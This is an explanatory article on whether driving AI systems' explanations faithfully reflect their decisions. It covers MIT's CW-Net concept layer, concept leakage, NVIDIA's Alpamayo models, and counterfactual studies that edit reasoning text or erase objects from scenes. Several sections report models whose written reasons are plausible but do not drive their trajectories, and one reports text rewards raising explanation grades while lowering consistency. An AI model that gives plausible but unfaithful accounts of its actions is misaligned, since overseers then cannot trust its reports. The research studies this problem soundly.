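Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with a simulator in which the car's own moves determine what it meets next. The original planner came close to the best entries in the nuPlan competition, although it was slightly weak at starting from a standstill. CW-Net drove almost identically, with a reported difference of less than 1% on every measure.

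The concept labels were much less accurate. On scenes that were not in the training data, mean recall was 77% and mean precision was 23%. If 100 scenes had a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with those figures would flag 77 of them, but it would also flag about 258 scenes without one. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31, and mean accuracy was 54%.

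Some of those false alarms may come from how the training data was labelled. If a busy street is labelled with only one scene type, a classifier that correctly recognises a second situation there will be marked wrong. MIT News describes a training set of 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene, and says its size helped make the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. But the published paper's supplementary results show classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

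A false alarm can still accurately explain why the car braked, so a supervisor has to treat the screen as information about the planner and keep checking the road separately. With precision this low, anyone who relied on the screen to know what was ahead would often be wrong.

### What a score can carry besides its name

The researchers' main claim is that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful. Eoin Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who co-led the research, makes a stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), writing that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. He contrasts this with natural-language explanations, which can be easy to understand but inaccurate.

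The researchers gave the new reward layer only the concept scores as input, so anything that makes the planner prefer one candidate to another must pass through them. Saliency and attention maps offer no such guarantee. The design ensures that the scores caused the choice, but not that each score contains what its name suggests and nothing more.

Researchers call the problem concept leakage. It occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the named concept and later layers use that information. Suppose the classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a probability of 91% behind a lorry and 87% behind a car. Both count as yes, so the screen would show the same label. But the reward layer could learn to favour a longer gap whenever the probability is above 90%, and the planner would then be responding to lorries without the screen showing it.

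CW-Net has ample capacity for this. The original planner condensed each candidate into a single number, its reward. CW-Net passes several concept scores per candidate, so small variations in those scores could encode the old reward almost intact. Encoding it lowers the imitation loss. In joint training, that loss normally adjusts the concept classifier as well as the reward layer, so it would push the classifier toward encoding the reward. The concept loss only weakly opposes this, because shifting a confident yes from 91% to 87% increases it very little.

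Low scores can also leak. In the preprint's formula, the reward layer uses the raw scores, while the screen shows percentages. In the invented example below for "close to cyclist", the reward layer multiplies the raw score by 0.5.

| Candidate | Raw score | Probability | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with a wide gap | −5 | 0.7% | −2.5 |
| Pass with a narrow gap | −9 | 0.01% | −4.5 |

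The concept gives the wide pass a two-point lead, which could easily decide the manoeuvre. But the screen would show less than 1% whichever candidate won, so a driver would reasonably conclude that the cyclist had made no difference.

The simulation results make leakage more likely, though they don't prove it. If the reward layer used only the answers to questions such as "is there a stopped vehicle ahead?", and most of the positive answers were wrong, the car should have driven worse, but its driving barely changed. Either many of the apparent errors came from poor labels, or the scores contained useful information that their names don't describe.

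Engineers could measure the leakage by rounding every score to yes or no and rerunning the simulations. Any drop in driving quality would show how much the finer variation had mattered. To investigate a single phantom brake, they could give all 146 candidates the same "approaching stopped vehicle" score, which removes that concept's influence on the choice. If the planner still stopped, something else must have caused the stop.

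The choice of names also limits the explanations. If a planner slows on wet roads but its developers never defined a concept for rain, the decision still has to pass through the existing concepts. The screen might then show "approaching stopped vehicle" only because that score is usually high when the car slows down. A general name like "close to another vehicle" also doesn't identify the vehicle. A saliency map might, so an engineer might want both. Like a planner's costs, concept scores cover only the candidates that the planner generated.

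### Parked vehicles

The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car, on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, a support engineer ran the software and a researcher directed the tests. The screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory in green and the concepts as percentages. Tomov says the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps, which produced some odd behaviour for CW-Net to explain.

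The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area itself was the reason, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked alongside. To test whether the parked cars were the cause, the driver took manual control, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car drove off. Kenny and colleagues found that, across their tests, this concept's probability tracked the car's speed closely enough to predict when it would stop and start at this spot.

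This is decent evidence against the driver's first belief, since the car would now drive towards the same area. But moving the test car also changed its position and perhaps its angle on the road. Moving the parked cars instead would have isolated their effect better.

This test also used a variant of CW-Net. The concept classifier ran in parallel with the layer that chose the trajectory, so the planner would have made the same choice with the classifier switched off. The guarantee of causal faithfulness therefore does not apply. The Rundown likewise describes the direct link between concepts and decisions as a feature of the paper's "principal architecture". The classifier's output was still a reasonable clue to what the planner was responding to, because it was based on the planner's internal numbers, but the driver's experiment is the evidence that supports the explanation here.

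### The traffic cone

In another case, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked on the screen shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place.

They also checked that the two stops were alike. They stretched the recordings in time to align them, then measured the distance between the curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the car's speed. Randomly chosen events were more than 200 apart on average. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" jumped above 50%.

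Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training examples labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" and behaved as the drivers in them did. Tomov reports that the explanation also helped the team fix the fault.

Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation but gave weaker support to the researchers' own, because everything else about the location stayed the same, including the map, the route and any other objects nearby. One of these presumably triggered the false match, but the concept layer can't show which. An engineer would have to keep editing the scene, one item at a time, until the score dropped. The engineer would at least know which score to watch, and could first check whether the object list contained a vehicle. If it didn't, the fault was in the planner, not perception.

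### The cyclist

In each test on the track, the driver approached the cyclist manually and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, which was consistent with the driver's initial belief that it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But the probability of "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they changed their mind and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

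This is the only one of the three tests in which an explanation changed how someone supervised the car, and the change was for the better. But the test involved one driver repeating the same approach, with no comparison driver who lacked the display. Repetition alone might have made the driver more cautious, though people often relax when a machine succeeds repeatedly.

A low reading on the screen is also ambiguous. It could mean that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, or that the classifier was missing a cyclist whom the planner was taking into account through other scores. The researchers settled this later when they found that perception had detected the cyclist but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists.

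So if the driver now believed that the car did not detect cyclists, that belief was still not quite right. The difference matters much more to an engineer than to a driver, who should slow down in either case. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists or that the focal loss did not work. But neither adding cyclist data nor fixing the loss would be enough by itself if the planner receives no usable information about cyclists, and CW-Net's classifier can't recover that information because the encoders are frozen.

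CW-Net's explanations are also limited because they cover only the trajectory that the planner chose. Control software and safety systems act after the planner, and in this case the rule-based backup system overruled it and stopped the car. The concept scores were informative about the planner but did not explain the braking that the driver felt. A separate indicator that lit up whenever the backup system braked would have made the problem much more obvious.

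Of the three tests, only the cone test had concept scores that fed into the decision that moved the car. In the parked-vehicle test the classifier had no control, and in the cyclist test the backup took over. The only evidence from a real car that concept scores can faithfully explain its movement is therefore one phantom brake that recurred at one location. The other two tests show that a concept display can prompt useful suspicion, but it can do this even if the concepts it shows did not cause the car's movement.

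### Studies with participants

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations would affect other people as they had affected the driver. They ran an online study with 120 participants that recreated the key events of the three car tests. One group received CW-Net's explanation for each event, while the other received a generic explanation so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

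Average agreement was 3.37 in the group with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the other group. The gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Ratings also varied almost twice as much in the CW-Net group (a standard deviation of 1.63, compared with 0.89), so the explanations changed some people's ratings much more than others'.

The result shows that people give up a wrong belief when given a specific alternative, but not that they do so because the alternative is true. If the explanation in the cone test had been "low sun on the camera", participants might have dropped the cone theory just as readily. A third group given a specific but false explanation would have helped separate the effect of a faithful explanation from that of a merely plausible one. The researchers also chose events where they already knew the driver had been wrong. In everyday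 driving, a person's first guess is often right, and a display with many false alarms could lead them to abandon it.

Participants in the preprint's study also did not have to predict what the car would do, but the published paper has different studies that did test prediction. The Rundown describes an online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation because speed and steering help people guess what a car will do next. MIT News reports that the online studies used real situations from Las Vegas roads and that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behaviour. In the 99-person study, the improvement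 extended to surprising events.

Tomov describes collecting data with CW-Net on public roads around Las Vegas, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car manually in the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. The planner's concepts therefore could not have caused the car's movements in those recordings. If participants were predicting those movements, they were predicting the behavior of a human driver, whom the planner had learned to imitate. Concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" could help them do this by drawing attention to something important in the scene. The study can still show that the concepts are informative, but it is weaker evidence that they help people anticipate the planner's own mistakes, such as stopping for a vehicle that isn't there.

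Nine experts is also a small number for judging how well the method serves the engineers and safety drivers most likely to use it, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces crashes. According to The Rundown's summary of their project page, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a display for production cars would have to avoid distracting them.

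## How driving models put their reasons into words

A written explanation can mention anything, such as a wet road or a mattress in the lane, whereas a concept layer can report only the situations its developers named in advance. People can also read a written explanation without training. Several groups have therefore built driving systems that write out their reasons, using three main designs.

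A captioner writes about a decision the controller has already made. A side-by-side model uses the same internal features to produce text and a trajectory separately. A text-first model writes the text, then uses it as one input to compute the trajectory.

| Design | What it guarantees | Can the text affect the trajectory? | How the text can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | At most, that the text network received the actual decision | No | The reason suits the scene but played no part in the decision |
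| Side by side | Both outputs start from the same features | No | The two outputs rely on different features |
| Text first | The text existed before the trajectory | Yes, but it may not | The trajectory depends on the images alone |

None of these matches the guarantee in CW-Net's main design, where everything that influences the choice has to pass through the concept scores.

### Captions for a finished decision

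Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built an early system for explaining a car's driving in words (*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2018). They trained a neural network to predict the car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam images. They then froze that network and trained a second one to write what the car was doing and why, for example that it was stopping because the light was red.

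The second network received the predicted commands, which helped it describe the manoeuvre correctly, but getting the reason right was harder. The researchers tried to tie the reason to the controller through the controller's attention map. In one version, the text network reused that map. In another, it made its own map, and training penalised any difference between the two. A third version had no such tie. In one scene where the controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead, the tied versions' explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the untied version's was that the car was turning right.

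Three people then judged explanations for 250 stretches of video. At least two of the three accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the untied version and 62.4% from the version with the shared map. Each version led the next by four or five stretches of video, which is too few to show that the tie helped. The judges rated whether an explanation was correct for the video, and a correct explanation can still fail to match what made the controller act.

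The training data has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues built their dataset, BDD-X, from 6,984 videos of human driving, about 77 hours of footage. They asked people who knew US driving rules to describe each action and its reason as a driving instructor would. These annotators had not driven the cars, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotators' reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations. A captioner trained on BDD-X therefore learns what an observer would say about a human driver. If the controller brakes for a shadow while a lorry is visible in the distance, the captioner could easily give the lorry as the reason.

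### Driving and commentary in one model

LINGO-1, a 2023 model from the British company Wayve, commented on driving but did not control the car. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* describes LINGO-2, which followed in 2024, as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. In LINGO-2, a vision model turns camera images into tokens, and a language model combines these with the car's speed and route to produce both a trajectory and a commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*.

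Shared features can make the text more informative. If they represent a shadow as a stopped car, the commentary may mention a stopped car, which would help an engineer find the error. But the commentary could also mention a cyclist the trajectory doesn't account for. *SimLingo* warns that a driving model's answers about a scene can be inconsistent with its behaviour unless developers ground the language in actions.

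An engineer can test a text-first model by replacing its text and checking whether the recomputed trajectory changes, as researchers have now done with several models. Even in these models, it matters how the language model connects to the planner. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* includes one model whose planner receives a special planning token from the language model instead of the text itself.

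### How Alpamayo gets from a sentence to a trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo family uses the text-first design. The company described the first model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and later renamed it Alpamayo 1. Panda and colleagues tested this model by erasing objects from street scenes.

The driving model's backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. The backbone takes in recent data on the car's motion and images from its cameras, then writes a reasoning trace that NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. The trace is usually one sentence that links a decision to its cause, for example that the car is stopping to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk.

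A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by diffusion, which means that it starts with random numbers and refines them in steps. The numbers represent the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. During training, NVIDIA mixes the values from a recorded drive, *a*, with random noise, *ε*:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded drive). The network learns to output *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recording. For example, if the recorded acceleration is −2 and the noise is +1, the halfway mixture is −0.5 and the correct direction is −3. Following that direction for the remaining half gives −0.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = −2, the recorded value. A new drive has no recording, so the action expert starts from noise and takes five or ten such steps. A standard motion formula turns the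 result into positions on the road.

At each step, the action expert can use the backbone's internal numbers for the text, the images and the car's motion. It needs the images because a sentence about slowing for a cyclist doesn't specify how hard to brake or where the lane bends. But with this access, it could produce a good trajectory without using the text. The released model takes four frames from each of four cameras. At 160 tokens an image, an example size given in the paper, that makes 2,560 image tokens, compared with about 40 for the text.

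### Where the reasons come from

NVIDIA made new training labels because the reasons in existing datasets were often poor. Some only advised caution, and others cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some mentioned events that happened after the driver had acted, because the labellers had watched the whole clip.

For the new labels, a labeller starts from a keyframe, typically half a second before the driver changes speed or direction. The labeller watches the two seconds before the keyframe and notes anything that might influence the driver, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. The labeller watches the six seconds after the keyframe only once this is done, then chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering, and writes a sentence linking it to the causes already noted. If the car is behind a stopped vehicle in a queue at a red light,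 the labeller should give the stopped vehicle as the cause, because it is more immediate than the light.

People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way, with the recorded trajectory as an extra input. It also graded a sample of the labels by answering true-or-false questions about them. A model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but GPT-5's grades agreed with human graders' in 92% of cases.

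These labels are more precise than those in BDD-X, but they are still an observer's account of someone else's driving. NVIDIA also selected clips with a clear decision and a visible cause, and the labellers discarded unsafe or illegal driving. The labellers could mark a cause as unobserved, but the selection should make this rare. A model trained on such data gets hundreds of thousands of examples of a car slowing for a good reason and very few of a car slowing without one, so it is likely to generate a good reason even when it brakes for a shadow.

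Adding the reasoning traces improved the driving. NVIDIA compared the model with one trained on the same clips to output only trajectories. In difficult scenes, the best of six trajectories was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres without reasoning. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. These gains could come from the model using the text as it drives or from better features learned in training, so they don't show that the text influences the driving.

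### Rewarding better explanations

After the model learned to imitate the labels, its text and trajectory still sometimes didn't match. In one case, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA addressed this with reinforcement learning. The model generates several text-and-trajectory pairs for each scene, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

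The score had three parts. A large reasoning model graded the text from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A rule-based check gave 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matched the trajectory in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The last part penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. NVIDIA added the parts one at a time.

| Training | Text grade (0–5) | Text matches trajectory | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
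|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus text reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus consistency reward | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the text, the explanations earned much better grades but matched the trajectory less often, so they became more plausible but less faithful. The consistency reward reversed the decline, although about one case in six still failed the check in the final version.

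The check compares only the manoeuvres, not their causes. If the text describes the car as slowing for a cyclist and the trajectory slows, the model gets the full reward even if a shadow caused the slowing. The model can also get the full reward by learning to predict its own trajectory and describe it in advance, so that the text matches the trajectory without influencing it.

NVIDIA ran this experiment on a version with 0.5 billion parameters, while the released Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, the larger model was trained only by imitation, and NVIDIA added reinforcement learning in Alpamayo 1.5. The improvement in consistency is therefore weak evidence about the Alpamayo 1 that outside researchers have been testing.

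### What NVIDIA claims for transparency

The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists a backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, with training data that includes about 3.7 million reasoning traces. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* states that the traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". NVIDIA's developer guide to the model adds that having both a reasoning trace and a trajectory makes it easier to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or trajectory generation.

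Anyone can inspect the text, and a mismatch between the text and the trajectory is a useful warning. If the text mentions a stopped car when the road is empty, an engineer would suspect a perception error, but that diagnosis would be correct only if the text reflects what the action expert used.

NVIDIA's benchmarks don't establish how faithfully a model explains its own driving. On the company's test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, its Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scores 0.502. GPT-5.5 plays no part in producing Alpamayo's trajectories, so a high score evidently reflects only how well a model explains a scene.

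The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, not in cars. Developers use them as teachers for smaller models that fit a car's computer, and NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. If an engineer runs Alpamayo 2 Super, one of the teachers, on a log of such a car braking, its text explains what the teacher would do, but the smaller model may have braked for another reason. The teacher can also label recorded drives. By default it receives the path the car went on to take, so it works as a captioner in that role, although it is a text-first model when it plans.

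### The cost of writing it out

A text-first model has to finish writing its text before it can compute the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the time for each step on a high-end graphics card. Processing the images took about 20 milliseconds, writing 40 tokens of text took 70 and producing the trajectory took 9. The total of 99 milliseconds is just under the usual limit of 100. Without the text, it would be 29. At 65 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. At the same writing speed, a 200-token explanation would take 350 milliseconds, during which the car would travel about 10 metres.

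This is one reason why Alpamayo's traces are so short. Other developers train a model on long explanations but have it write short ones, or none, on the road. Some models write only when a scene seems difficult, and NVIDIA lists this as a possible next step for Alpamayo. It would save time but could leave phantom braking unexplained, because a model that has mistaken a shadow for a stopped car may treat the scene as routine and write nothing.

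A driving model can also keep its reasoning in hidden states, the network's internal numbers, without putting it into words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, includes an example called OneVL. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. Both are far too slow for a moving car, but the comparison suggests that a model can skip the written reasoning without driving worse.

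Hidden states have other advantages besides speed. Tang and colleagues point out that the words "bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, even though a car has to avoid both objects. Hidden states can also carry exact distances and speeds that a sentence would leave out. But nobody can read them. A developer could train a second network to translate them into sentences, but that network would be another captioner, with the same risk of giving plausible but false reasons.

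### How people word driving explanations

Developers who want text explanations have to decide how to phrase them. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 16,392 explanations from BDD-X, which average about 14 words each. They used three GPT models to sort the explanations into 32 driving situations. The models matched two human experts 91% of the time when the experts agreed on the situation, but only 60% of the time when the experts had to settle a disagreement by discussion, so some explanations don't fit neatly into one category.

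Most explanations follow a few sentence patterns. They name the car and its action, and often add a place and a cause, as in "the car turns left at the intersection because the light is green". When the car has to avoid a sudden hazard, people usually give the reason in a single short clause. For planned manoeuvres such as overtaking or preparing to change lanes, they more often add phrases about what the car is going to do. The vocabulary also changes with the situation, so explanations at traffic lights mention the colour of the light, and those about pedestrians mention crossings and walking.

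Zadeh and colleagues suggest that a driving system could fill in a small set of templates instead of composing sentences freely. This would make the wording easier to control and check. It could also make the reasons more faithful if developers took the cause from the planner's records, such as the object with the highest collision cost. In the earlier example of the shadow under the bridge, the system would then report a stopped vehicle ahead.

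The patterns partly reflect how Kim and colleagues collected the data. Their form had separate boxes for the action and the reason, which encouraged annotators to give one of each. The annotators could pause and rewind the video, so their sentences may differ from what people would say in a moving car. All the explanations are in English and describe driving in the United States. *X-Blocks* analysed how people write explanations but did not test whether listeners understand them better when they follow these patterns.

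## Tests of whether the stated reasons steer the car

A text-first model may compute its trajectory without using its text. Tang and colleagues call this the core risk of written descriptions. Researchers can test for it by changing only the text. If a model has written that it is stopping for a pedestrian, they can replace that sentence with one saying the road is clear and check whether the car still stops.

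### Editing the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran this test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning trace for a recorded scene, edited the trace, and had the model compute a trajectory from the edited version. They kept the images, the car's recent motion and the random seed the same. One edit changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" into a nudge to the right for a truck on the left.

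A model may react to any change in wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning. They calculated the effect of an edit in each scene as

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between two trajectories at matching moments. Suppose that reversing the decision moves the path 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path 0.2 metres. The change in meaning then accounts for 0.7 metres. For a sense of scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

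The table gives the average effects in metres. ORION's come from 799 scenes in a public dataset and the others from 349 drives recorded by NVIDIA. A negative number means the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision copied from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated with a template | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
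| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in the decision stated in its text. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.639 metres, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA, which generates its text and trajectory as one sequence of tokens, and ORION, whose planner receives a planning token instead of the text, both responded more to losing the text than to a different decision. Alpamayo 1 responded strongly to one way of changing the decision and weakly to the other two, so the exact wording may have mattered as much as the meaning.

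The 19% doesn't measure the text's share of control over the car, because blanking the cameras removes the lane, the lights and all the traffic, while the edit changes one decision. Even a model that followed its text completely might score well below 100%. The average distance also leaves out direction, so a path that moved 0.6 metres may or may not have moved the way the new text described.

The edited text also usually contradicts the images, and a safe model should sometimes ignore it. If a researcher inserts "the road is clear" when a pedestrian is standing in the road, the car should still stop. A small effect on the car's driving could therefore mean that the text never matters, or that it matters only when the images are ambiguous.

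### False reasons in a simulator

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) also measured the direction of the effect in *VLADriveBench*, using the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road with a green light, giving Alpamayo 1.5 a false text about a pedestrian reduced the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average. A false text about a car reduced it by 0.39 metres, and a text that called for acceleration increased it by 0.08 metres.

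These differences added up when the researchers inserted the false text at every planning step and let the simulated car drive. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the text about another vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. To check their method, they removed the model's own text and reinserted it in the same way, which changed nothing in any of the 24 experiments.

In one trial that resembled phantom braking, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a suburban route in all four attempts while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced its text with instructions to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The false reasons had evidently helped cause the car to get stuck.

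NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, and CARLA's images look different. Nguyen and colleagues expect this difference to weaken the images' influence, so they treat these effects as an upper limit. They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The text's influence depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA added for Alpamayo 1.5, partly to make text and trajectory agree. But they also say Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

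ORION's text also affected its path, but not through the meaning of the words. The researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive, which shortened the path at three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet of the three models, ORION's text matched its changes of speed most closely overall, so someone who only compared the text with the driving would have wrongly judged ORION the most faithful.

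### Driving from recent motion

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, an earlier study by Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), suggests what may determine how the car drives when the text does not. The team trained driving models on about 50,000 scenes, with explanations written by GPT-4.1. They then trained other versions with some of the information missing and compared how well each planned the next three seconds.

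| What the model had | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and the car's motion and route | 92.56 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.58 |
| Only the car's motion and route | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning, but not motion or route | 54.56 |

A model given no images and no reasoning did as well as the complete one. It had learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. This shortcut resembles causal confusion, in which a network brakes because it is already braking. Song and colleagues propose that current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product and that the plan comes mainly from such shortcuts. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasoning and planning in their models.

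Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one particular model uses its text. That is a fair criticism of the table above, but Song and colleagues also ran two tests on trained models. In one, they replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. In the other, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned manoeuvre changed sides while the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

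The study's models received speed and past positions as text in the prompt, which may have made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. Reasoning is also less likely to matter over only three seconds. A car on a clear road will mostly continue as before, so reasoning has little chance to help in a test made up largely of such moments. The study shows that a model can score well without using its reasons, but it doesn't show whether Alpamayo does the same in a difficult scene.

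### Removing the object named in the text

A text can name the true cause of a manoeuvre without helping to cause it. Suppose a network detects a cyclist and uses that detection both to write the text and to slow the car. Editing the text would not change the trajectory, even though the text was correct. If a researcher removes the cyclist from the images, both the text and the trajectory should change.

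Manalu and colleagues edited out the objects that each model's text had given as its reason. They did this for 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Their software also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded edits that left a trace, such as the glow of a missing car's tail lights. Each model then wrote a new text and computed a new trajectory.

None of the new texts referred to the missing object as if it were still there, so the models do not simply produce a likely reason regardless of the images. But the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original text gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason for nudging right. After the edit, the text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

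The researchers found these mismatches by inspecting the outputs but give no rate, so one cannot tell whether they are common. If the text stops mentioning an object when it is missing from the images, that shows only that the text depends on the images. The object may still have had no effect on the path.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

The same researchers ran a simpler test on unedited scenes. When the text committed to going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. They called a path leftward if its last point lay to the left of the car's initial line of travel.

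| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, public dataset | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA recordings | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA recordings | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA recordings | 71 of 155 | 46% |

On this measure, Alpamayo's text predicts its direction about as well as chance. The median end points for "left" and "right" texts were 0.01 metres apart in Alpamayo 1.5, compared with 7.06 metres in AutoVLA on the public dataset.

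The measure ignores the shape of the road, which is a serious weakness. A car that travels a distance *d* around a bend of radius *R* ends up roughly *d*²/2*R* to the side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, it covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. On a gentle bend with a 500-metre radius, the car ends up about 4 metres to one side, far more than in a typical nudge around a parked car.

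*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a clear example from Alpamayo 1.5 of a path that matched the text but that the direction test would have counted as a contradiction. The text called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The lane bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left.

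Yu and colleagues had people judge whether text and trajectory matched in 100 pairs, and the people found 26 mismatches. The researchers then asked AI models to judge the same pairs. Given only positions relative to the initial heading, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 15 of the 74 matching pairs and caught 18 of the mismatches. Adding positions relative to the lane reduced the wrong rejections to 4 and raised the number of mismatches caught to 21.

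The path's last point also won't show a nudge if the car moves left around a bin and returns to the middle of its lane before the six-second path ends. AutoVLA's high score on the same NVIDIA recordings does not rule out either problem. The 7-metre gap on the other dataset suggests that many of AutoVLA's stated directions were turns at junctions, which would be large enough to outweigh the effect of a bend in the road.

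Roads bend both left and right, so in a large enough sample the "left" paths should still end slightly further left than the "right" ones. With 155 scenes and displacements of several metres, that difference could easily disappear, so the result does not settle whether Alpamayo's stated directions are reliable. A fair repeat would measure the largest movement away from the lane centre at any point on the path.

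The human judgements were more favourable, but they covered all manoeuvres, not just sideways ones. Yu and colleagues examined 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 and rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly because the images did not support the description. Of the remaining 100, 74 matched the trajectory. Many of these concerned keeping to a lane or following a car, which are easy to get right.

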